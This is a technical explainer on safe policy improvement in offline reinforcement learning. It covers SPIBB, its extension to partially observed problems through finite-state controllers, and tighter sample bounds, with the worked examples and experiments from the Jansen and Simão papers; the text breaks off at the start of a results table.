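# Nils Jansen and Thiago Simão on safe policy improvement with baseline guarantees

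## How a new policy can be guaranteed against the old one

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions that earn rewards. It starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is already in use and logs of what happened under it. The task is to compute a better policy from those logs alone, with a guarantee that the new policy will not do much worse than the original.

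Reinforcement learning usually proceeds by trial and error, but in many systems the errors do too much harm. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, note that companies, hospitals and investors will not normally deploy an untested policy without some assurance about its performance. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, observe that in crop management or clinical tests the results of a decision may take years to appear, so a bad update can stay in force for a long time. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, give the example of a firm that has logs of inspections and repairs on a fixed schedule and wants a better schedule for a new machine. Learning from a fixed dataset such as these logs, with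 no further contact with the environment, is called offline (or batch) reinforcement learning.

Nils Jansen and Thiago Simão work on decision-making under uncertainty, a field that spans AI, formal verification, optimisation and control theory. Jansen wrote his doctoral thesis on finding bugs in probabilistic systems, joined Radboud University in 2017 and has held a chair at Ruhr University Bochum since November 2023. Simão took his doctorate at Delft, worked under Jansen at Radboud and is now an assistant professor in Eindhoven. They co-wrote the SPI paper on partially observed problems just mentioned and *More for Less* (2023), whose other authors include Wienhöft and Suilen. They worked in separate teams on other SPI problems, Simão on unknown baselines and large state spaces and Jansen on unsafe baselines.

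### The model and the guarantee

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), rewards R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the current state s, takes an action a, collects the reward and moves to a next state s′ drawn from P. (An agent that sees only part of the state may need a policy with memory, which complicates matters.)

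A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return in an MDP M, written ρ(π, M), is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from a fixed initial state. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36 per cent of an immediate one. V denotes a known bound on the size of any return. If no single reward exceeds R_max in size, V can always be set to R_max/(1−γ), though a smaller bound is often available.

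The dataset records the state, action, reward and next state for each step the baseline policy π_b took. N(s, a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is how many of those times led to s′. The estimated transition probability is N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a), so if 30 out of 40 attempts led to s′, the estimate is 0.75. The MDP with these estimates as its transition probabilities is the estimated MDP, M̂, which the papers call the maximum-likelihood MDP or MLE-MDP.

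An SPI method must return a policy π_new such that

Pr[ ρ(π_new, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where M is the true MDP, which nobody knows. The admissible loss ζ is the shortfall that the user tolerates. The probability refers to the luck of the draw in collecting data. With δ = 0.05, at most one in twenty of the datasets that the baseline might have produced may lead to a policy that misses the mark by more than ζ.

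"Safe" therefore means only "not much worse than the baseline", so a safe policy can still cause harm. If the baseline steers a delivery robot into a wall once in every hundred trips, a new policy that does the same satisfies the guarantee. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) write in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPI methods of this kind assume the baseline is safe and put no bound on the actual safety of the new policy. The return is also an average over possible runs, so a policy with a good return can still have terrible individual runs.

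### Why solving the estimated MDP is not enough

The obvious method, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, is to treat the estimated MDP as the real one and compute its best policy. This method is unreliable for actions that the baseline rarely took. If the logs contain only one attempt at an action, and it happened to end next to the goal, the estimated MDP gives that outcome probability 1. Maximising over such estimates favours flukes, because the new policy takes a rare action every time if it happened to turn out well in the logs, and merely skips it if it turned out badly.

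Errors can also spread, because the value of a state enters the calculation for every state that leads to it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors on weakly represented actions propagate through learning this way. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) note in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities, so there is a risk even with decent estimates.

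Laroche and colleagues show the effect on a five-by-five grid, where a move goes in the requested direction 75 per cent of the time and the only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. Their baseline has a return of 0.4, and the best policy has a return of 0.6. Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but it produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even from very large datasets, because some state-action pairs still occurred only once or twice. When they collected the data with a uniformly random policy, Basic RL was safe with 100 or more trajectories. This supports their diagnosis that the failures came more from uneven coverage than from a lack of data.

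One remedy is to demand enough data everywhere. If every state-action pair satisfies

N(s, a) ≥ 8V²/(ζ²(1−γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy for the estimated MDP falls at most ζ short of the best policy for the true one. The baseline cannot beat the best policy, so the SPI guarantee follows.

The derivation starts from a bound that Weissman and co-authors published in 2003 on how far an estimated distribution can stray from the true one. They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between the two distributions (the L1 distance). After N samples, the probability that this distance reaches ε is at most

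(2^|S| − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2).

The factor 2^|S| appears because the L1 distance is twice the largest gap between the true and estimated probabilities of any set of next states, and |S| states have 2^|S| subsets.

This covers one state-action pair, and there are |S||A| of them. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate goes wrong is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, so Petrik and colleagues allow each pair a failure probability of δ/(|S||A|). Solving for ε gives

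ε = √( (2/N) · log(|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ).

Laroche and colleagues, who estimate the rewards from data as well, have an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

An error of ε in the probabilities at each step can change the estimated value of what follows by up to εV, and discounting limits the total error in the return to εV/(1−γ). This bound applies to both the policy that appears best and the true best policy, so the total loss is at most 2εV/(1−γ). Setting that equal to ζ and solving for N gives the requirement above.

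Halving ζ quadruples the number of samples required, which tends to be far larger than the number real logs contain. A more basic obstacle is that the condition covers every state-action pair, including actions the baseline never takes. A deterministic baseline always takes the same action in a given state, so the counts for all other actions stay at zero however long it runs.

### SPIBB: keeping the baseline where data are scarce

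Earlier methods with a guarantee tended to either adopt the whole new policy or keep the baseline unchanged. Petrik and colleagues wanted to mix the two state by state. They consider every MDP within the error bounds around the estimate and look for the policy whose worst-case advantage over the baseline is largest. Each comparison evaluates both policies in the same MDP. In one of their examples, the optimal policy earns 11 against the baseline's 10 in one possible MDP, and −9 against −10 in another. It is better by 1 in both, but a test that compares its worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (10) would reject it. Petrik and colleagues also proved that their optimisation problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method for solving it in general is known.

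SPI with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche and colleagues, uses a rule that takes little computation instead of finding the exact optimum. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline. The algorithm uses a count threshold N∧, which the user chooses.

1. Count the samples N(s, a) for every state-action pair and build the estimated MDP.
2. Mark every pair with N∧ samples or fewer as uncertain.
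3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, compute the value of each action in the estimated MDP, on the assumption that the agent follows the current policy afterwards.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly its baseline probability. Move all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.
5. Go back to step 3 with the new policy, and stop when nothing changes.

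The procedure must repeat because changing the policy in one state alters the value of actions that lead there. Laroche and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy for the estimated MDP among those that keep the baseline's probabilities on uncertain state-action pairs.

Take a single state with three actions and N∧ = 10:

| Action | Baseline probability | Samples | Estimated value | New probability |
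|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 40 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.2 | 3 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The third action has by far the highest estimated value, but that estimate comes from only three samples, so the new policy keeps the action's baseline probability of 0.2. The baseline split the remaining 0.8 between the other two actions, and the new policy gives all of it to the second. Basic RL would have taken the third action every time.

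Suppose the three samples were lucky and the third action is really worth −2, while the other two estimates are right. The baseline's value in this state is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.52. SPIBB's is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.72, and Basic RL's is −2. SPIBB's gain of 0.20 over the baseline would be the same if the third action really were worth 5, because both policies take it equally often and its value cancels in the difference.

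The same caution can prevent any improvement. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) points out that if the baseline is deterministic, the new policy cannot differ from it unless the method can generalise from one state to another. Under SPIBB, the actions such a baseline never took keep probability zero.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. In the table, the variant would change nothing, since the third action has the highest estimate. If that estimate were 0.5, the variant would drop the third action and give the second one probability 1. The proof of safe improvement does not apply to the variant, but in most of their experiments the variant performed better than the original and was safer. The original did slightly better when the data came from a random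 policy. They attribute this difference to a reasonable baseline's tendency to pick better-than-average actions, which the variant can exploit and which random data lack.

### What the loss formula says

For the original SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues prove the SPI guarantee with

ζ = (4V/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ].

The first part is an error term, and the bracket is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated MDP. If the error term is 0.05 and the estimated gain is 0.20, then ζ = −0.15. A negative loss is a certified improvement, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy beats the baseline by at least 0.15.

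The proof rewrites the MDP so that the agent chooses only among well-sampled actions. When the agent follows the baseline's fixed probabilities, the proof treats those steps as part of the outcome of the agent's last free choice. Every remaining choice has more than N∧ samples, so the Weissman bound applies with N∧ in place of N. The theorem assumes that the baseline produced the data, because otherwise the outcomes of these longer stretches would not match the logs.

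In this rewritten model the authors bound the error in one policy's return by 2εV/(1−γ), twice the earlier figure, and they suspect that the extra factor of 2 is an artefact of the proof. Two policies make it 4εV/(1−γ). As Wienhöft and colleagues spell out, a user who wants to fix ζ in advance cannot yet know the gain and has to count it as zero. The threshold then becomes

N∧ = 32V²/(ζ²(1−γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ),

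four times the number that the earlier condition required. The difference is that pairs below this threshold no longer void the guarantee, since SPIBB leaves the baseline alone there.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) report in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* that in practice users generally pick N∧ and δ by hand instead and compute ζ afterwards. The resulting ζ can be too large to be useful. The grid described above has 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.05 and N∧ = 20, a setting Laroche and colleagues used, the error term is about 128. A new policy can fall at most 0.4 below the baseline on this grid, so a guarantee that it will fall no more than 128 below is empty.

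The formula is also loose because its error term depends on N∧ and not on how much of the policy changed. If N∧ is high enough, every pair is uncertain, so the new policy equals the baseline and the true loss is zero, but the formula still gives a positive ζ.

### How the experiments measure safety

Because these bounds are so loose, the practical case for SPIBB rests on experiments. An average over experiments can hide the failures that SPI is supposed to prevent, so most of the papers report the conditional value at risk (x%-CVaR), which is the mean result of the worst x per cent of repeated runs. Each run generates a fresh dataset, computes a policy from it and evaluates that policy. Laroche and colleagues did 100,000 runs on the grid, so their 1%-CVaR is the average over the 1,000 worst policies.

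The 1%-CVaR suits the guarantee because both concern unlucky datasets. If it is above the baseline's return, at most 1 per cent of the runs can have fallen below that return. Calculating it requires a simulator in which the experimenter can work out each policy's true return, which someone with only logs does not have.

By this measure, the looser variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline on the grid, and the original did slightly worse. A rival method that penalises rarely observed actions matched SPIBB on average with a well-tuned penalty, but its worst runs on small datasets were catastrophic.

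How much SPIBB helps depends heavily on the baseline. Laroche and colleagues also tested baselines of varying quality on randomly generated MDPs with 50 states. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe, if a small loss is tolerated. When the baseline was barely better than random choice, Basic RL did better than SPIBB both on average and in its worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB kept the old behaviour for too long when there was little data.

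They also tried a neural-network version on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and velocities. Exact counts make no sense there, so they used a measure of how many similar situations the data contain, and the theorem for finite MDPs no longer applies. With 300 runs, the 10%-CVaR they reported is the average over the 30 worst policies. The standard deep learning method did much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the mean for thresholds of 1 and above, and the 10%-CVaR for thresholds of 8 and above.

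## Policies with memory for partially observed problems

SPIBB counts how often each action occurred in each state, so it needs to know the true state, which many logs don't record. An inspection report lists what the inspector could see but not how worn the machine is inside, and a robot stores sensor readings rather than its exact position. Earlier SPI research on such problems covered only policies that react to the latest observation. In an AAAI 2023 paper, equal first authors Simão and Suilen, together with Jansen, extended it to policies with memory.

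### From states to histories

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a finite set Z of observations to an MDP. When action a leads to state s′, the agent receives observation z with probability O(z | s′, a) and does not see s′ directly. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state.

In Tiger, a standard test problem, the agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a noisy hint of the tiger's location. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 91 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the other one, so it may have to listen several times and combine the hints.

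The agent's history h = z₁a₁z₂a₂…z_t is the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and the history's length is the number of observations. Anyone who knew the model could use Bayes' rule to turn a history into a belief b(s | h), the probability of each state given that history.

Every POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are these histories, called the history MDP. If the agent takes action a after history h and then observes z, the next state is the longer history haz. Its probability is

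P(haz | h, a) = Σ_s b(s | h) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · O(z | s′, a).

The agent always knows its own history, so this MDP is fully observed. SPIBB still cannot use it directly, because it has infinitely many states. Even short histories rarely repeat. With two observations and three actions, there are about 20 million possible histories of length 10, and each can occur at most once per trajectory. Almost every count would stay below the threshold N∧, so SPIBB would return the baseline nearly unchanged. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Offline RL with Observation Histories*, found a similar obstacle for offline methods that penalise uncertain estimates. When these methods use histories as states, the worst-case error bound grows exponentially with episode length.

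### Finite-state controllers

A policy that runs on a real machine cannot store an unlimited history. A finite-state controller (FSC) has a finite set 𝒩 of memory nodes, a start node, an action rule ψ and a memory rule η. In node n with observation z, it draws an action a from ψ(n, z) and then moves deterministically to the node η(n, z, a).

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, give the example of a robot on a grid that sees only the colour of its cell and must avoid certain cells. One good plan, which a controller with four nodes can carry out, is to move right three times and then go up and down between a blue and a grey cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the first three all succeed with probability 0.729, after which the robot can stay safe for ever.

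A controller that remembers the last k observations needs up to (|Z| + 1)^k nodes, where the extra 1 allows for empty slots at the start of a run. Larger controllers can come as close as desired to the best possible return, but for some POMDPs no finite controller reaches it. Finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

### The assumption and the construction

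Simão and colleagues therefore consider only problems in which, for some k, every history longer than k is bisimilar to one of length at most k (their Assumption 1). Two histories are bisimilar if every action has the same expected reward after both and leads with the same probabilities to histories that are again bisimilar.

Under this assumption, the infinitely many histories fall into finitely many groups. Treating each group as one state gives the finite-history MDP, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the POMDP. The groups are then matched to pairs ⟨n, z⟩ of a memory node and an observation, which an FSC can track. The method has four steps.

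1. Record the baseline's memory node n at every step of the logs, next to the observation, action and reward.
2. Treat each pair ⟨n, z⟩ as a state. Count how often each action occurred there and which pair came next, and build the estimated MDP from these frequencies.
3. Run SPIBB on the estimated MDP, applying the threshold N∧ to the count of each action in each pair.
4. Read the result as a new action rule ψ′, and combine it with the old nodes and the old memory rule to form the new FSC.

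The method does not require knowing the hidden states or how many there are. It keeps the controller's memory rule fixed, so it can improve how the controller chooses actions based on its memory but cannot change what information is stored.

The choice of memory therefore matters, because the guarantee needs a controller whose nodes separate histories that end in the same observation but are not bisimilar. Suppose the first observation reveals which of two buttons will give a reward for the rest of the run, and all later observations are blank. Every long history is then bisimilar to a short one that began the same way, so Assumption 1 holds. But a controller that stores only the latest observation has no record of the rewarding button after the first blank, so its pairs ⟨n, z⟩ merge histories that are not bisimilar.

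Simão and colleagues also assume that the baseline depends only on the observed history recorded in the logs. If an engineer chose repairs partly by the sound of the machine without recording it, the frequencies in the logs would mix the effect of the repair with the reason for choosing it.

The method also inherits SPIBB's inability to improve a deterministic baseline, which affects their maintenance example. A fixed inspection schedule is easy to write as an FSC whose nodes count the weeks, but the method would return the same schedule unless the baseline had varied its actions.

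### The bound

For the finite-history MDP, Simão and colleagues prove the SPI guarantee (their Corollary 1) with

ζ = (4V/(1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|𝒩×Z||A|2^|Z|/δ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ].

This is the SPIBB formula with pairs ⟨n, z⟩ as states, except that the corollary has 2 to the power |Z| where substituting the number of states would give 2 to the power |𝒩×Z|. The exponent comes from the Weissman bound, where it is the number of possible outcomes of one step. In a general MDP, any state might come next. Here the memory rule determines the next node, so given the current pair and action, the next observation determines the next state. At most |Z| next states are therefore possible, however large the memory.

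With 2 observations, 3 actions, 9 memory nodes (enough for k = 2) and δ = 0.1, there are 18 pairs and the logarithm is log(2 · 18 · 3 · 2² / 0.1) ≈ 8.4. With an exponent of 18, it would be about 19.5. For a fixed error term, N∧ is proportional to the logarithm, so the smaller exponent cuts the required samples per pair by 57 per cent. Wienhöft and colleagues later tightened SPI bounds differently, by using an equivalent MDP with at most two possible next states per state-action pair.

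The result is still far too loose to certify anything at realistic sample sizes. With γ = 0.95 and N∧ = 100, the highest threshold in the paper's experiments, the error term in this example is about 33V, but two returns can't differ by more than 2V. Reducing the error term to V would require a threshold of about 107,000.

The paper's Theorem 2 states the same bound for the full history MDP, with the number of histories, |H|, in place of |𝒩×Z|. Simão and colleagues prove it by applying the Weissman and union bounds used for MDPs to histories. When there are infinitely many histories, the logarithm is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Capping episodes at 300 steps would make the number of histories finite, but the logarithm for the same sizes would be around 540. Hardly any history would occur often enough to pass the threshold, so the useful guarantee depends on Assumption 1.

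### Experiments inside and outside the assumption

The experiments cover one problem that nearly satisfies Assumption 1 and two that do not. In CheeseMaze, an agent starts in a random cell of an 11-cell maze and senses only which of the four directions are blocked. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every other step. The agent can usually tell enough about where it is from two successive observations, except in histories where the observations are the same, so the maze nearly satisfies the assumption with k = 2.

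Tiger does not satisfy the assumption for any k. Each further hint in the same direction makes the agent slightly more certain, which changes the expected reward of opening a door, so the histories cannot be divided into a finite number of exactly equivalent groups. The same problem arises in Voicemail, where an agent must save or delete a message without knowing whether the user wants to keep it. The reward is −1 for asking, which gives a noisy answer, 5 for a correct choice, −10 for a wrong save and −20 for a wrong deletion.

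Simão and colleagues trained each baseline for 5,000 episodes with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and then randomised its choices so that the logs would contain varied actions. The baselines used the last one or two observations (k = 1 or 2). For each baseline and each dataset size, from 1 to 10,000 trajectories, they generated 500 datasets. They ran SPIBB with thresholds from 5 to 100 and compared it with Basic RL. The new policy used either the same number of observations as the baseline or one more. Adding an observation is possible because a larger controller can reproduce a smaller one by ignoring the extra memory. They evaluated every new policy over 10,000 episodes. With 500 datasets, the 1%-CVaR is the mean of only the five worst policies.

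When data were scarce, basic RL did considerably worse than the baseline on all three problems, even on average. On Tiger and Voicemail, its CVaR values were often too low to appear on the plots.

In the maze, with k = 2, SPIBB reliably improved on the baseline even at N∧ = 5, where only the 1%-CVaR dropped. On Tiger and Voicemail, also with k = 2, it beat Basic RL at every dataset size, though its worst runs were slightly unreliable at low thresholds. A higher threshold or one more observation of memory reduced this problem. The Tiger and Voicemail results are encouraging but purely empirical, since the theorem does not apply to either problem.

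SPIBB failed most clearly on Voicemail with k = 1, where the baseline reacts only to the latest observation. As the dataset grew, SPIBB with the same memory converged to a policy worse than the baseline. Raising N∧ from 5 to 50 did not fix this, but giving the new policy one more observation of memory at N∧ = 50 did. Extra memory also helped on Tiger.

### Randomness as a substitute for memory

Simão and colleagues attribute the failure to the baseline's randomness. Once every count exceeds N∧, SPIBB no longer has to copy the baseline anywhere, so it always picks the action with the highest estimated value. This does no harm in an MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal, but in a POMDP a policy with too little memory may need to randomise.

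A corridor with two identical-looking cells shows how memory can help. Action A moves a robot from the first cell to the second, and action B moves it from the second to the goal, for a reward of 1. The wrong action leaves the robot where it is. A memoryless robot that always takes the same action never reaches the goal, so its return is 0. One that chooses between A and B by coin toss at each step eventually reaches it, with a return of about 0.86 when γ = 0.95. One bit of memory, recording whether the robot has already taken A, raises the return to 0.95.

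Suppose the coin-tossing robot is the baseline and SPIBB has plenty of its logs but no memory, so it treats the two cells as a single state. In the logs, action A never leads to the goal, while B does half the time, because half of the attempts at B happened in the second cell. The best policy for the estimated MDP is therefore always to take B, with an estimated return of about 0.95. In reality, a robot that follows this policy stays in the first cell forever, since B worked half the time in the logs only because the baseline also took A.

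More data only make the wrong estimate more precise, and a higher threshold only delays the change of policy. With enough data, the error term in the ζ formula shrinks towards zero, and the formula would certify a gain of about 0.08 where the true loss is 0.86. The formula does not apply here because the corridor violates Assumption 1 for k = 1. The corridor satisfies the assumption for k = 2, and a controller that records whether A has happened yields correct estimates and the best policy.

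*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) draws the same distinction, in a more general setting, between a finite-memory policy's computed value in an approximate model and its value in the original environment. The effect of randomness was known before the SPI paper. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018), which Jansen co-wrote, notes that randomisation can simulate memory to some extent. According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), random policies are most often advantageous when the controller is small compared with the optimal one. This fits the Voicemail results, where the serious failure occurred with the smallest memory.

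Adding memory spreads the same logs over more pairs, so fewer pairs are above the threshold. A user with little data may have to choose between a memory too small for the problem and a new policy that hardly differs from the baseline.

### Replacing exact equivalence with a distance

Exact bisimilarity is a strict condition. In Tiger, an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of the tiger's location and one that is 99.99 per cent sure should act alike, yet their histories are not bisimilar. Simão and colleagues propose replacing the condition with a distance that measures how much two histories differ in their rewards and in what follows. A method could then merge close histories and add the resulting error to the admissible loss ζ. If merging changed each policy's return by at most e, ζ would grow by at most 2e.

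No SPI paper appears to have done this by December 2026. The recent methods of Engelen and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues still assume a fully observed MDP. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove a safe-improvement theorem for learned representations with a distance between them, but they too assume a fully observed MDP, and their theorem is mainly for agents that keep collecting data. It requires that any action's probability grow by a factor of less than 1/γ, an increase of about 5 per cent at γ = 0.95.

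Another way to relax the assumption is to use policies based on a finite window of observations. This approach relies on filter stability, meaning that the influence of old beliefs fades as new observations arrive. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) gave what it describes as the first rigorous proof that such policies are nearly optimal, with an explicit rate. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) derived conditions under which the error falls exponentially with the window length.

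Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, estimate the model by counting windows in a single trajectory, much as Simão and colleagues count memory nodes. Their windowing error is at most 4(1−ρ)^(m−1)/(1−γ)², where m is the window length and ρ measures how fast old information fades. In their two-state test problem the guaranteed ρ is only 0.0025, so with γ = 0.95 the window must be about 2,950 steps long for the bound to fall below 1. They use no baseline policy, instead collecting data with uniformly random actions and comparing the result with the optimal policy.

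Hong and colleagues come closest to the proposal, grouping histories by a bisimulation distance in offline learning. Their error bound depends on the number of groups instead of the number of histories, plus a term for the inaccuracy of the grouping. In a first-person maze, adding the distance to an existing method raised the mean reward from 0.64 to 0.71, and from 0.43 to 0.58 when the agent started far from the goal. In the word game Wordle it made almost no difference, apparently because the existing method was already learning similar groups. Their bound, too, measures the shortfall from the optimal policy rather than the baseline. It also depends on the error in the learned distance, which a user with only logs cannot calculate because doing so requires the true model and the optimal policy.

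## Getting the same guarantee from less data

SPIBB needs more samples per state-action pair as the number of states grows, mainly because the term 2^|S| in its loss formula allows for every state as a possible next state. Most actions lead to only a few states, but logs alone are not enough to rule out the others. In partially observed problems, a controller's memory rule shrinks the exponent. Wienhöft and colleagues set out to reduce the exponent to 2 in every MDP, with no extra knowledge of the problem. Wienhöft and Suilen were equal first authors and developed the method, and Simão, Dubslaff, Baier and Jansen contributed ideas and helped present it.

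### Splitting an action into two-way choices

An action might lead to s₁ with probability 0.5, s₂ with probability 0.3 and s₃ with probability 0.2. Two successive draws can produce the same distribution. The first is between s₁ and "not s₁", with probability 0.5 each. If the result is "not s₁", the second draw gives s₂ with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 or s₃ with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying along each path recovers the original probabilities, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for s₂ and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for s₃.

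To write this as an MDP, Wienhöft and colleagues add an auxiliary state for "not s₁". The agent has only one action there, which earns no reward, and the discount factor is 1, so passing through the state doesn't discount later rewards. Every policy therefore has the same return as before. An action with k possible next states needs k − 2 auxiliary states. Treating all actions this way produces a two-successor MDP, in which no state-action pair has more than two possible next states.

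The logs convert in the same way. If 40 attempts led to s₁ 20 times, to s₂ 12 times and to s₃ 8 times, the first stage has counts of 20 for s₁ and 20 for the other two states, and the second has 12 for s₂ and 8 for s₃. Multiplying the estimated probabilities across the stages gives the original frequencies, so returns in the estimated MDP do not change either. The conversion adds no information, since it only splits each recorded step into a series of yes-or-no outcomes.

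Neither conversion changes any return, so a bound on the loss in the two-successor MDP also holds for the original MDP. The user never has to build the larger model. SPIBB runs unchanged on the original counts, and only the formula that links N∧ to ζ is different.

The price is a larger number of states, at most |S|²|A| including the auxiliary ones. Putting that number into the SPIBB formula in place of |S|, and 2² in place of 2^|S|, gives the new threshold:

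N∧ = 32V²/(ζ²(1−γ)²) · log(8|S|²|A|²/δ).

The old threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the new one grows with its logarithm. The new threshold is at least as good whenever 2^|S| ≥ 4|S||A|. With four actions, this holds from seven states upwards, so the old threshold is better only in tiny problems with many actions. Allowing three successors instead of two would need fewer auxiliary states and give the same threshold, while allowing four or more would give a worse one. Wienhöft and colleagues chose two because a choice between two outcomes permits a further improvement, described below.

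The printed proof appears to have a gap. In the example, only about half of the attempts reach the auxiliary state, so the second stage has about half as many samples as the first, and in a long chain the last stages may have hardly any. The proof lists auxiliary states among those where the policy must follow the baseline, and it applies the error bound only to the first stage. Following the baseline determines the agent's choice of action, but the estimated probabilities of that action's outcomes can still be wrong. The original SPIBB proof could treat such steps as part of the outcome of the last free choice because its exponent allowed for every state as an outcome, which an exponent of 2 does not.

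The missing errors can be large. Suppose an action leads to each of 250 states with equal probability. After 10,000 samples, the L1 distance between the estimated and true probabilities averages about 0.13, but the error term behind the new formula allows only 0.06 (with four actions and δ = 0.1). The new threshold may still be correct, because a policy's return depends on the average value of the next states, and the sampling error of one average does not grow with the number of states. Proving the threshold correct on that basis would take a different argument.

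### Exact intervals for two outcomes

The Weissman bound works for any number of outcomes, but it requires more data than necessary when there are only two. With two outcomes there is only one unknown, the probability p of the first. Wienhöft and colleagues start from a uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally plausible before any data arrive. After k₁ occurrences of the first outcome and k₂ of the second, p follows a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1, which directly gives an interval that contains p with any desired probability.

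This interval is widest when the two outcomes occurred equally often, so that case gives a bound for all the others. Write I⁻¹_q(a, b) for the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. The loss is then

ζ = (4V/(1−γ)) · (1 − 2·I⁻¹_{δ_T/2}(N∧/2 + 1, N∧/2 + 1)) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ],

where δ_T = δ/(|S|²|A|²) is each pair's share of the permitted failure probability. (The theorem as printed lacks the 2 in front of I⁻¹, but the paper's own summary of its formulas includes it, as does the restatement by Engelen and colleagues.) No closed formula gives N∧ for a chosen ζ, so the user finds it by binary search.

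The prior slightly changes the meaning of δ. In the original guarantee, the environment is fixed and only the dataset is random. A beta interval describes how plausible different values of p are after seeing the data, which depends on how plausible they seemed beforehand. Wienhöft and colleagues extend the result to other beta priors, but the guarantee is still an average over the environments the prior allows and does not necessarily hold for each one.

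### Certified thresholds and used thresholds

Wienhöft and colleagues compare the bounds on a hypothetical MDP with 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1. At 100 states, SPIBB's original bound requires about 100 million samples per state-action pair, the two-successor bound 21 million and the beta-based bound 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues say the original bound requires 10 times as many samples as the two-successor bound at around a hundred states, but by their formulas the factor is about 5 there and reaches 10 only near 250 states. At a million states, the original bound requires nearly 900 billion samples per pair and the two-successor bound about 45 million.

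Even 16 million samples of each action that the new policy might change is far more than real logs contain, and Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible. Thresholds used in practice are around N∧ = 20. With that threshold, 25 states and the other parameters as before, the error term is about 126 under the original bound, 93 under the two-successor bound and 62 under the beta-based bound. All three are far above 2, the largest possible difference between two returns when V = 1. The two-successor error term falls to 2 only when N∧ reaches about 43,000.

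A later method by other researchers avoids the number of next states altogether. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, change the baseline only where an action has at least N∧ samples and its estimated value is no lower than the baseline's. Their proof works with the average returns that followed each action in the logs, so it needs no bound on the transition probabilities. The new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

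(V/(1−γ)) · √( (1/N∧) · log(C/δ) ),

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ samples. If the baseline keeps to a small part of a large problem, C may be tiny compared with |S||A|. On the 25-state example, the bound is about 12 even if all 100 pairs have enough samples. That is a fifth of the beta-based figure and still says nothing useful. The formula also gives no credit for an estimated gain, so it can limit a loss but never certify an improvement.

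### Experiments with matched thresholds

Since none of the certified thresholds is practical, Wienhöft and colleagues tested their bounds indirectly. They picked a threshold for SPIBB by hand and used the original formula to compute its ζ. They then found the lower thresholds at which the two new formulas give the same ζ, and ran SPIBB with all three thresholds.

They used three problems. Gridworld is the 25-state grid from the original SPIBB experiments. In Wet Chicken, which also has 25 states, a canoeist earns more by paddling closer to a waterfall but must start again after going over it. In Resource Gathering, which has 376 states, an agent collects gold and gems on a grid where enemies may attack. The table shows the lowest of the three settings for each problem.

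| Problem | Original bound | Two-successor bound | Beta-based bound |
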